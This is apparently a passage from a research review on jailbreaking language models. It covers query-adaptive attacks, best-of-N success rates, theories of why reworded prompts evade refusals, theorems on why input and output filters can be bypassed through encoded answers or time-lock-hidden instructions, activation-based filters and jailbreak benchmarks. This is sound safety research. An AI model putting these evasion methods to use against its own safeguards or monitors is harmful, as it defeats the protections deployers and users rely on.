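The ceiling depends on everything the interface returns, which may include more than the answer. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments on seven models, attacks needed about a thousand queries when they could use only the answer text, about a hundred when the interface also returned word probabilities, and a few dozen when it showed the model's full reasoning. These attacks used each reply to write the next query, and attacks that did not adapt needed far more queries. The paper's estimates of leaked bits mostly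 concern whether an attack will succeed, not a hidden fact like the murderer's name, so they are not comparable with the library figures.

When a reply shapes the next query, the attacker is using it as input to the query side as well as post-processing it. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates these jobs by using different modules for prompt generation, evaluation and the decision to retry.

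The 64% figure also assumes that every query has the same 5% chance. If the chances vary around that average, 64% is only an upper limit, as in the earlier example with two queries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For example, with parameters 0.4 and 7.6, which give an average of 5%, the paper's formula gives an expected success rate of about 41% after 20 tries.

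Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same effect in data from earlier jailbreak experiments. For a single prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially as the number of tries grows. The average of this chance over many prompts typically shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, because a few very resistant prompts come to dominate it. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of tries, and the average attack success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

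The ranking of attacks by success rate can therefore change as the number of tries grows. When Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single try had the higher rate by the 15th try.

Counting a query as broken when any one of N replies succeeds also assumes that the attacker can recognise the successful reply. This is easy if all the others are refusals. Suppose instead that the assistant never refuses and names one of the four suspects at random each time. Its replies give the user no information (0 bits) about who did it, but a list of 20 contains the right name with probability 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, so a judge who knows the answer will almost always count the query as broken.

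*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule and counts a query as broken only if all N tries succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N succeed is p^N, so an attack that works 95% of the time passes a 20-try test only about 36% of the time. The stricter rule measures reliability, which matters more to an attacker who cannot check the replies.

### The deployer's filters

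The deployer's two filters also differ in timing. An input filter runs before the model answers, so it has to judge a query without knowing how the model would respond, and it may block one that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly. Its advantage is that it receives the whole submitted prompt, including any request for an answer in another form. The deployer cannot observe R, but such a request is evidence that R exists.

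An output filter processes the answer itself, so it can normally only preserve or reduce the information the answer conveys, and R cannot restore what the filter has removed. However, a filter with its own information about C can increase what the answer conveys, as an attacker with such information can. For example, if a filter with access to the ending blocks only the correct name from the assistant that names suspects at random, each name that gets through belongs to an innocent suspect. The filter raises the information conveyed per exchange from zero to about 0.31 bits.

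The output filter has no information about what the user will do next. It may pass "Yes, the murderer is on the cover" because the sentence names nobody, although a user with the book can identify the murderer from it. A filter that handles only English may pass the answer in French. The 2023 paper *LLM Censorship* formalizes this second gap as a theorem about invertible transformations.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues argue that the usual tests, which judge replies one at a time, also miss what an attacker can learn by combining them. These tests assume what the paper calls a security adversary, who wants the model to produce a forbidden text, so each reply counts as a success or a failure. An inferential adversary wants to learn something and can combine several replies that are each acceptable alone.

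Glukhov, Han and colleagues therefore propose a layer that limits information instead of looking for forbidden text. It returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty one. This multiplies the expected leak by t. With t = 0.1, an assistant that always names the murderer leaks 0.2 bits instead of 2, the same as the assistant that refuses 90% of the time.

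To keep the leak from one question below a chosen limit, the deployer sets t to that limit divided by the worst-case leak. Leaks from separate questions can add up, so limiting the total over many questions requires a much stricter limit on each. Keeping the total for 20 questions to 0.2 bits means allowing 0.01 bits for each, provided the replies meet the paper's independence condition. The value of t is then 0.005, so the assistant answers one question in 200. The assistant answers harmless questions at the same rate, wherever the deployer applies the layer.

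## Why can a rewritten query get an answer when the plain one is refused?

Safety training usually leaves the forbidden knowledge in the model. The library's assistant still contains the ending of the novel it refuses to discuss, so a query transform only has to prevent the refusal. Researchers have several explanations of how rewording can do this, but none is settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons as still insufficiently understood.

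### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that later papers still use as a starting point.

They call the first "competing objectives". A chat model's training rewards it for predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict. Suppose a user tells the library's assistant to write like an enthusiastic reviewer and then asks for the ending. The style instruction is harmless, so the model follows it. Once the reply has an enthusiastic opening, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation.

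The second cause is "mismatched generalisation". A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. If the model learned to read French but was trained to refuse using only English examples, it can understand a French question that its safety training didn't cover.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, most of them built on these two ideas, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. For each of 32 harmful requests, at least one method worked on each model, which shows that the models were vulnerable but doesn't explain why.

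Better evidence comes from changing one part of the rewritten query at a time. A method that dictated the opening of the reply got on-topic answers from GPT-4 for 7 of 32 requests (22%), but only 2 (6%) when a plain greeting replaced that opening. A method that restricted the phrasing of the reply fell from 8 of 32 (25%) to none when the researchers reversed its instructions. The first comparison is weak evidence because the difference is only five requests, and on Claude v1.3 neither version got any on-topic answers.

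Comparisons between models give evidence for mismatched generalisation. One encoded form of the requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The lower rate doesn't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer, because 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seems to have trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack and even refused a harmless request in the same format, but other families of attack still worked on it. This would be expected if safety training protects mainly against the kinds of prompt it covers.

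All of this evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because they could observe only the models' responses. The success rates are also out of date, since they come from tests of early 2023 models.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers with a model's weights can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A direction in the space of activations can track a concept. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews research on these directions, including a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues that found one controlling refusal and later studies that found several.

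*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) measured one signal for whether the model treats a request as harmful and another for whether it will refuse. Comparing them helps distinguish the two causes. If objectives compete, the harmfulness signal should remain while the refusal signal weakens. If safety training doesn't cover the new wording, the harmfulness signal may be absent.

A rewritten query can weaken the model's refusal signal, its harm signal, or both. In that study, some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the harm signal stayed, but persuasive rewording sometimes reversed the harm signal too. *HARC* (2026) found a different pattern for each of three attacks. A persona script lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. Rewrites by a second language model lowered the harm signal and left the refusal signal intact, and a wrapper made of program code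 suppressed both. For the first two attacks, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its answer, but too late to change the direction of the answer.

A harm signal that survives the rewriting could mean that the model's objectives compete, or that its safety training fails to generalise at the link between recognising harm and refusing. *SpecCloak* (2026) cites evidence for each explanation. Deng and colleagues found that attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that favour continuing the text compete with heads related to safety. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing.

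In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) distinguished jailbreak prompts from harmless ones using the activations of open models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. They caution that the layers where activations best separate the two kinds of prompt do not necessarily cause the jailbreak. Some of the models had no safety training, so part of the difference in activations must come from something other than evading refusal.

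### The statistical account

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) start from the range of responses a model could give. They split a prompt into a concept, which is the content requested, and the wording around it. (They call the wording a "query", which is different from the original query q of earlier sections.) For example, "How does this novel end?" and "Describe this novel's ending as a critic would" have the same concept. The attacker may change only the wording.

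For a given prompt, the model assigns a probability to each of n possible responses. These probabilities add up to 1, so each prompt corresponds to a point in a space called a simplex, which is a triangle when n is 3. Su and colleagues divide this space into two zones using a threshold p. In the harmful zone, the harmful responses have a total probability of at least p, and the rest of the space is the safe zone. At the boundary, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average to get one harmful response.

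Suppose the threshold p is 1% and the assistant reveals the ending 0.2% of the time when a user asks plainly. The plain question is in the safe zone. A rewording that raises the rate to 1% is in the harmful zone, even though the assistant still withholds the ending 99% of the time.

Alignment aims to move the model's responses to harmful concepts into the safe zone. The usual training method rewards preferred responses but penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Any response the earlier version could give therefore keeps some, perhaps tiny, probability. Wei and colleagues had blamed the same penalty for competing objectives.

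The main theorem concerns an attacker who can move the model's point by a distance ε. Su and colleagues prove that this attacker finds a jailbreak with probability at least

1 − γ(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where the probability is over the models that training might have produced. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and a grows with the number of harmful responses. The factor γ measures how densely those models cluster in the part of the safe zone beyond the attacker's reach, compared with an even spread over the whole simplex.

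For example, suppose there are 1,001 possible responses, of which 101 are harmful, with p = 10% and ε = 0.05. Treating the paper's approximation for a as exact gives a Φ of about 0.94. With γ = 1, the attacker succeeds at least 94% of the time. The guarantee falls to 43% with γ = 10 and disappears when γ exceeds about 18. In a space with a thousand dimensions, even modest clustering can make γ far larger than 18. The theorem is titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it guarantees little against a training method that reliably places models deep in the safe zone.

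It also depends on several assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which responses are possible, and the wording changes only their probabilities.
- An aligned model rarely gives a response unrelated to the concept.
- Alignment leaves the harmful responses possible.
- The attacker can find wordings that move the model's point by ε.

The last assumption takes for granted much of what needs explaining about the attack, since the theorem doesn't derive ε from how a model reads text. The second assumption fits encoded queries poorly, because GPT-3.5 Turbo often gave unclear responses to them, and even a model that can decode a query may answer it less accurately. Su and colleagues also note that their framework treats every concept as either harmful or harmless and may not fully cover multi-turn conversations.

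They tested a remedy based on the theory. For harmful prompts only, they changed the drift penalty so that it kept the new model close to the earlier version's responses to a safer form of the prompt. The average attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests and attacks, fell from 42.00% to 36.95%, and the score on a helpfulness test fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The result supports their diagnosis of the penalty, but the experiment used only one starting model and did not test the theorem.

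### Refusal-escape directions

The statistical account does not explain how rewording a query changes the model's output. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* uses calculus to study this, which is possible because a model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can change gradually. Text itself changes in jumps, since no sentence lies halfway between an English question and its French translation.

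The paper takes a refused prompt and a successful jailbreak of it, lines up the passages they share, and fills the gaps with zero vectors so both have the same length. It then draws a straight line from one set of vectors to the other. Most points on the line correspond to no text, but the model can process them, so researchers can follow the model's shift from refusing to answering.

At each point, the gradient g gives the small change to the input that most increases the model's tendency to answer. Part of that change may also alter how the model interprets the request. Removing that part from g leaves a refusal-escape direction. Moving the input a small distance in this direction increases the tendency to answer while keeping the harmful meaning fixed, to a first approximation.

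As a toy case, suppose the input is two numbers and only the first affects the meaning. If g = (3, 4), the refusal-escape direction is (0, 4). A model whose refusals depended only on harmful meaning would have g = (3, 0) and no such direction.

The paper proves that each refusal-escape direction is an exact sum of contributions from the model's operations. One contribution, the "terminal source", arises at the end of the computation. It is the part of the choice between answering and refusing that the model's representation of harmful meaning does not explain.

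The trade-off with usefulness follows from a property of analytic functions, the very smooth functions that power series describe. If two analytic functions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. Some contributions, including the terminal source, vanish only under exact conditions. Unless those conditions hold, the model's main processing modules have to cancel these contributions near harmful prompts, which also fixes what the modules do near harmless prompts. If good answers to harmless prompts require the modules to behave differently, no setting of the weights achieves both the cancellation and the good answers.

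The conclusion is conditional, because the paper does not prove that the two requirements differ in any real model. It also applies only to eliminating refusal-escape directions exactly. An analytic function can be extremely close to zero in one region and large in another, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that gives good answers while keeping these directions negligible. The paper leaves partial suppression to future work.

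Its experiments tested five kinds of attack on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 pairs of refused and successful prompts for each combination. In the first experiment, adding blank positions to a refused prompt was enough to expose a refusal-escape direction. The direction was zero before the padding only because of how the researchers had defined harmful meaning.

In the second, refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering, and the terminal source contributed most consistently. Many prompts already produced a successful jailbreak within the first 5% of the line. These findings fit the theory, but the method may have biased the results towards it. The researchers derived the answering direction from the same successful pairs they analysed. They also represented harmful meaning by a single direction in a very large space,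 so subtracting it may remove little, whatever the cause of the jailbreak. They leave for future work comparisons with failed attacks and tests of whether suppressing refusal-escape directions prevents jailbreaks.

### Why a transform can work on several models

A query transform that works on one model often works on another, which suggests that the models share a weakness. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as the average score a judge gave those ten responses.

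To compare two models, they recorded how each represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the most similar representations in each model, then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number on either list. If the two lists share 50 prompts, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models but varied widely between dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

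Correlation alone could reflect a shared history, so Angell and colleagues also changed how similar the models were. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, and included the trained model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In the largest of three such pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing about 59 neighbours out of 100 instead of 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then succeeded more often on the model it imitated. The researchers acknowledge that success did not track similarity exactly during training, and they tried only one training setup.

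The conclusion that jailbreaks exploit something deeper than safety training's failure to generalise goes a little beyond the evidence, because models that represent text alike may also have similar gaps in their safety training. A transform that exploits a gap in one model would then work on the other too.

The weakness may predate safety training. *One Leak Away* (2025) used a pretrained model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version that was not used to train the predictor. For models derived from Llama2-7b-chat, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time. This is what one would expect if fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from a shared base model, but it doesn't establish the cause.

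### Where the explanations disagree

According to all of these accounts, alignment leaves harmful abilities in place and controls access to them imperfectly. The accounts differ on what would improve that control.

| Explanation | What should help | Models in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | A different training objective | Three closed models from 2023 |
| Mismatched generalisation | Safety training as broad as the model's abilities | The same three |
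| Statistical account | More probability on safe responses | Versions of one open model |
| Refusal-escape directions | Weaker escape directions near harmful prompts | Five open models, 4–14 billion parameters |
| Shared representations | Safeguards outside the model | 20 open models, 0.5–70 billion parameters |

These explanations also differ in what they imply for more capable models. Mismatched generalisation predicts new weaknesses whenever abilities grow faster than safety training. The statistical theorem assumes no limit on a model's capacity, so it gives no reason to expect capability alone to help or hurt. Refusal-escape directions depend on how a model's operations fit together, so a larger model with the same design could still have them.

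The explanations differ most on whether the model still interprets the rewritten request as harmful. The theory of refusal-escape directions assumes that it does, so it cannot explain the persuasive prompts that reversed the harm signal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Mismatched generalisation can explain those prompts, but it less easily explains why a model would register the harm and answer anyway, unless the failure is in the link between registering harm and refusing. Different transforms probably succeed for different reasons, and researchers have been able to check whether the harm signal or the refusal signal failed only in open models.

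## What has been proved about filters on either side of a model?

Computer scientists have proved several theorems about what a deployer's input and output filters cannot do. Each theorem applies only to filters, users and models that fit its definitions, which are often stricter than they appear.

### A filter as a map into permitted strings

Glukhov and colleagues start with the set of all strings and let the deployer choose a subset P of permitted ones. A filter f then works as follows:

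f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise

where x′ is some permitted string, such as a stock refusal. Whatever goes in, a permitted string comes out. The definition fits both input filters and output filters, and everything depends on how the deployer chooses P.

A syntactic rule depends only on a string's text. For example, the library could forbid every string that contains the word "butler". This is easy to check, but it blocks "The butler serves tea in chapter one" and allows "The man who serves the tea did it". A semantic rule depends on the string's meaning. For example, it could forbid any string that reveals the murderer, which is much closer to what the library wants. Both theorems below concern semantic rules.

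### Program text and Rice's theorem

Language models read and write computer programs, so a semantic filter may have to judge a program by what it does. Glukhov and colleagues study this case using Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. The set of inputs that a machine accepts, called its language, describes the machine's behaviour. The deployer permits some languages and forbids others, and permits a program's text if the program's language is permitted.

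Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that if at least one language is permitted and at least one is forbidden, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can sort every program correctly.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will ever print the ending of a novel. For any program A, we could write a new program that runs A without showing its output and then, if A finishes, prints the ending. The new program prints the ending exactly when A finishes, so we could use the filter to work out whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

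The result covers both input and output filters, because a query can contain a program or step-by-step instructions that amount to one. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. They argue that the difficulty remains in practice and point to malware detection, where defenders still struggle to tell what a program will do.

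The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A cautious filter could pass only the programs it can verify, so it would never pass a forbidden program but would block some harmless ones. The number of harmless programs blocked would depend on what people actually submit, which a worst-case theorem doesn't address.

### The invertible-transformation theorem

The second theorem in *LLM Censorship* covers only strings of up to n tokens, which avoids the problem of unlimited memory. It assumes that a model told to apply an invertible transformation g will output g(y) instead of its answer y.

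Glukhov and colleagues then require semantic filters to satisfy a condition they call invariance. If y is forbidden and the user knows the inverse g⁻¹, then g(y) must be forbidden too. This is reasonable, because a French sentence that names the murderer spoils the novel for anyone who reads French.

The theorem states that if the user may have an inverse the deployer doesn't know, the only sets P that meet the requirement are the set of all strings and the empty set.

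Four strings are enough to show how this works. Suppose they are the only ones the library's assistant can produce.

| Label | String | Library's initial rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | "The butler did it." | Forbidden |
| b | "The library closes at six." | Permitted |
| c | "The novel has ten chapters." | Permitted |
| d | "I can't discuss endings." | Permitted |

Let g swap a and b and leave the other two alone. A user explains g to the assistant and asks who the murderer is. The assistant would have written a, so it outputs b. The user swaps back and recovers a.

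The output filter receives only b, the same string it receives when somebody asks about closing time. By invariance, b is forbidden for the user who knows the swap. The filter cannot distinguish that user from any other, so it has to forbid b for everyone. Swapping a and c rules out c in the same way, and swapping a and d rules out even d, the refusal. P is then empty. The only way to avoid this is to permit a from the start, in which case P contains all four strings.

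The general proof uses the same argument with more strings. It pairs some forbidden strings with an equal number of permitted ones and lets g map each forbidden string to its partner. The original definition of a filter also fails if P is empty, because no permitted string can serve as x′ and the deployer would have to return nothing.

### From "may know" to "must forbid"

The proof's weak point is that it generalizes from one user to all users. Invariance makes g(y) forbidden if the user knows the inverse, but the proof concludes that the string must be forbidden because a user may know it.

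That step is valid if the deployer requires that no forbidden content ever gets through, whoever is asking. Security engineers often work to such a standard, and Glukhov and colleagues argue that filtering should be treated as a security problem rather than a machine learning problem.

A deployer who accepts some risk can reach a different conclusion. Suppose 100,000 users receive string b in a year and 10 of them arranged the swap. Blocking b would prevent 10 leaks but also stop the other 99,990 users from learning when the library closes. The theorem contains no probabilities, so its conclusion is the same whether 10 users arranged the swap or 90,000 did.

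To describe the swap g, the user has to write out string a, and so already has the sentence the filter is meant to withhold. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually don't know that sentence and need a transformation that works without it. A user could assign a harmless sentence to each suspect, and the assistant's choice of sentence would then tell the user something new. A general-purpose cipher would also work, but it tends to produce gibberish, which a filter can block on appearance alone.

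### What the theorem leaves out

The assumption that models follow transformation instructions exactly was doubtful in 2023. Glukhov and colleagues note that models often made arithmetic mistakes and that a badly encoded answer may be impossible to decode. They expected tools such as code interpreters to remove this obstacle, so such errors give a deployer little lasting protection.

Tightly restricting the output is a stronger defence. The deployer can approve a short list of templates, which are sentences with blanks for details such as names and dates, and block everything else. Suppose the assistant may return only 1,000 approved strings of 20 letters each. About 2 × 10²⁸ strings have that length, so an encoded answer equally likely to be any of them would match an approved string about 5 times in 10²⁶. However, the assistant can never say anything its deployer did not anticipate.

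Even a short list of permitted strings can leak a forbidden text. With two strings, one can stand for "yes" and the other for "no", and a user who keeps asking can recover the text one bit at a time. This works only if the model can encode its answers this way and the input filter lets the instructions through, so Glukhov and colleagues also consider restricting queries to templates. If the model's answers are also deterministic, the deployer could replace the model with a lookup table, which would be safe but much less useful.

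Other defences do not depend on judging a single string. An operator can monitor users for suspicious patterns across many queries. Access control assigns security levels to users, tools and documents, and restricts who can use what. If an ordinary reader's assistant cannot open the file that contains the ending, no encoding will get the ending out of that file. This protects only information stored outside the model, not an ending the model learned in training.

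The theorem also covers only output filters that receive the answer alone. The exchange classifier from *Constitutional Classifiers++* receives the prompt too, so in the example it would have both the instruction to swap a and b and the reply. Glukhov and colleagues agree that their strict result does not apply to such filters, but they point out that standard cryptography lets two parties agree on a secret key while an observer reads every message. Even a filter that receives the whole conversation might therefore be unable to decode the answer. It would detect that the answer was unreadable, and could block the exchange for that reason.

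### Input filters that compute less than the model

Blocking unreadable text fails if the hidden message looks ordinary. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that, for some models, a prompt can contain such a message. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

The setting starts with a generator G that produces innocent prompts like those ordinary users write. G must have high entropy, meaning it can produce very many different prompts. A useful filter must pass nearly all of these prompts, since blocking everything would be safe but would make the model unusable.

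The theorem states that for any such G there is a model M′ and a second generator G′ with these properties:

- Prompts from G′ make M′ produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ and prompts from G apart.

A fast filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts also blocks about 1% of harmful ones, and making it stricter raises both rates together.

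The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing to solve, however many computers work on it at once. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed one in 1996. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The result is

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes p and q. Without the primes, nobody knows a way to avoid doing the squarings one after another. Whoever made the puzzle knows p and q, and can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

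For example, let p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Then n is 55, and the solver has to square ten times. The puzzle's maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 4 × 10 = 40, gets a remainder of 24, and computes 2²⁴ mod 55 in five multiplications. Both get 16. The saving is small here, but the maker's exponent stays below 40 even if t is a billion.

In the theorem, a prompt from G′ hides an instruction in such a puzzle. M′ has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The filter does not, and nothing that lacks the time can distinguish the puzzle from the random variation in ordinary prompts. To guarantee this indistinguishability, the 2026 version also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

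Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers routinely rely on similar ones. A large quantum computer could break the 1996 puzzle by factoring n, but newer time-lock puzzles are based on a problem that researchers expect to withstand quantum attacks.

### How far the input result reaches

In the formal guarantee, "significantly faster" means taking t^ε steps rather than t, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a million steps, the guarantee would cover filters limited to 1,000 sequential steps, but not a filter with a tenth of the model's time. If ε were close to 1, it would also cover much slower filters.

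Ball and colleagues compare this gap with current practice, where guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Their example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters and is far smaller than a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns computing time, not size. A small guard that reasons at length may take more sequential steps than a large model that answers immediately.

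The theorem shows that some model exists for which a much faster filter fails. It doesn't determine how much computing a filter needs for the models people actually use, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability.

The proof constructs M′ to search each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solve it and carry out the instruction inside. Ball and colleagues admit that such behaviour may be contrived, but they give two reasons to take it seriously. First, an outside body that imposes a filter without access to a model's weights needs the filter to work for every model, so a single counterexample defeats a general guarantee. Second, in 2016 an attacker took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case.

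The first reason is persuasive for a regulator who wants one filter that works on every model. But a deployer needs a filter for one particular model, and the theorem gives no way to estimate how closely that model resembles M′.

Once M′ has recovered the hidden instruction, it responds as the underlying model would have responded to the same instruction in plain text, so it produces the harmful output only if the underlying model would have complied. The theorem is therefore only about the filter and does not cover an aligned model that decodes a request, recognises it as harmful and declines.

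The 2025 version has two further theorems that allow the filter far more computing time. They hold against every polynomial-time filter, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size. Both assume that the model helps the attacker. In one theorem, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the attacker uses the model's public key, and only the model holds the private key. These results apply more to a model that someone has built or tampered with to cooperate than to an ordinary jailbreak.

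### Output filters and delayed harm

Ball and colleagues' theorem covers output filters that see both the prompt and the answer and may use more computing time than the model, as long as they run in polynomial time. The theorem would therefore still apply if a deployer switched to a somewhat larger filter.

A function H scores the harm of each output, with 0 for harmless text and higher numbers for worse text. Neither the model nor the filter has access to H while running, though both may have learned from examples. The score reflects an output's eventual effects in the world. One of the paper's examples is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem is about harm that is hard to recognise in the text, since an output filter would be easy to build if harm were easy to recognise.

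One result is that for every model M there is another model M′, about as fast, and a harm function H′ such that H′ scores the outputs of M′ as harmful, but no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the outputs of M.

The proof constructs H′ along with M′, using a time-lock puzzle to hide harmful content in an ordinary-looking answer. H′ is defined as the function that solves the puzzle and scores the hidden content. The time this takes grows exponentially with the running time of M, which is acceptable because H′ is a mathematical definition and never has to run on a computer.

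The time needed to solve the puzzle is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to read the answer. In a jailbreak, the response post-processing R has to recover the content, and a puzzle that takes too long for every efficient filter to solve also takes too long for R. R could solve a shorter puzzle, but so could a filter with as much time.

Attackers may still have more time, because an output filter has to finish while the user waits, whereas R can run for weeks. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that output filters fail if they are computationally weaker than the end user. They also stress that their construction needs no secret shared between the user and the model, unlike the encoded answers in *LLM Censorship*.

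Ball and colleagues prove a counterpart to the input theorem for rewriting defences, which edit the prompt instead of just passing or blocking it and so might damage a hidden instruction. The proof uses watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks that show a text came from a particular model. If a watermark survives every edit in some class E, then harmful prompts can be made to survive those edits too. No known watermark survives all edits, so the theorem does not cover a layer that rewrites prompts more freely than E allows.

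### Filters that read activations

All of these theorems concern filters outside the model. Glukhov and colleagues exclude methods that use a model's internal representations, and note that guarantees for such methods could be hard to establish. Ball and colleagues argue that their results are a reason to give auditors access to models' weights.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, tested a filter of this kind. It checks whether a user is trying to obtain private information from an assistant that has access to it. After the model has processed the prompt, but before it writes anything, the filter takes the list of activations a from one internal layer and computes a score:

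s = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_d w_d

The weights w come from training on prompts labelled as malicious or harmless. The system refuses a prompt if its score s reaches a threshold. With a = (2, 1) and w = (1, 3), for example, the score is 5, so the system would refuse the prompt at a threshold of 4.

The scoring adds only about 7,000 arithmetic operations on a model with 7 billion parameters, because the model has already computed the activations. This changes the comparison in the input theorem, since a filter that reads activations uses the model's own computation instead of repeating it with fewer resources. However, it reads them before the answer begins, so it could miss an instruction that the model works out only while writing.

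Das and Fioretto also tried the filter on encoded answers, the case that defeats semantic output filters in *LLM Censorship*. In their test, an assistant with access to a patient's records could share only certain details with an insurance agent, such as the patient's name, current conditions and latest hospital visit. The researchers added an instruction to encode the reply with a simple cipher. On the one model they tested, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, the filter still separated malicious prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy at all but the earliest layers, though the gap between the two sets of scores was slightly smaller than without the encoding.

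This result does not contradict the theorem, which is about filters that receive only the answer. NeuroFilter works on the input and finished before any encoded text existed, because only the answer was encoded and the request was in plain English. An ordinary text filter on the input might have caught the same requests. A harder test would encode the request as well.

The accuracy figures also need caution because the 16,000 single-prompt examples in the insurance data came from just 80 prompts, each paired with 200 patient profiles. Das and Fioretto ensured that no pair appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same prompt could appear in both with different patients, so the filter may partly have been recognising familiar prompts. The test also did not include an adaptive attacker, because the search that produced the malicious prompts was guided by the model's responses, not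 the filter's score.

The method also transfers poorly between tasks. A filter trained on general jailbreaks classified at most 65% of the insurance prompts correctly, where guessing would get about half. The directions that signalled a privacy violation in the insurance task and in a scheduling task were almost perpendicular, so a score on one is almost no help in predicting a score on the other. A deployer would have to train a new filter for each set of privacy rules, and preferably again after each fine-tuning. A deployer who rents a model through a text interface could not use the method.

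Das and Fioretto extended the filter to conversations by tracking how the activations change from turn to turn. They tested it on 450 conversations that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and 450 harmless ones. Accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90% on six models. Glukhov and colleagues describe a version of this attack in which the user asks for each part in a separate conversation. The filter would then have no history to track, and the deployer would again have to monitor the user.

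## Where are such pipelines tested, and how is success counted?

An attack success rate depends on the queries, the query transform, any response post-processing, the system under attack and the judge. A test bed holds some of these fixed so that researchers can vary the others and compare the results.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, each used a fixed set of queries and a fixed judge. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) also standardised the attacker's access and required contributors to publish their attack prompts. Either set of queries may have been in newer models' training data, which could lower the measured success rates without making the models safer in general. Xu and colleagues used HarmBench's requests, ran two checks and concluded that exposure alone does not explain why newer models resist attacks better.

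One paper applied 13 attacks to ten models released between 2023 and 2025. One attack, which searches for a suitable prompt automatically, succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests against six models and on 0% to 5% against the other four. Its average of about 58% is far from its rate on any single model. The paper therefore adds a concentration index, which divides each model's success rate by the sum of all the rates, squares the results and adds them up. With ten models, equal rates give 0.10, and success on a single model gives 1. The search attack scores 0.16, close to what six equal rates and four zeros would give. An attack with rates between 25% and 80% on every model scores 0.11.

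### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 gives each system every original query, or "seed prompt", both in plain form and transformed by a jailbreak, and keeps the system's settings and the judge the same. There are 264 seeds, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations.

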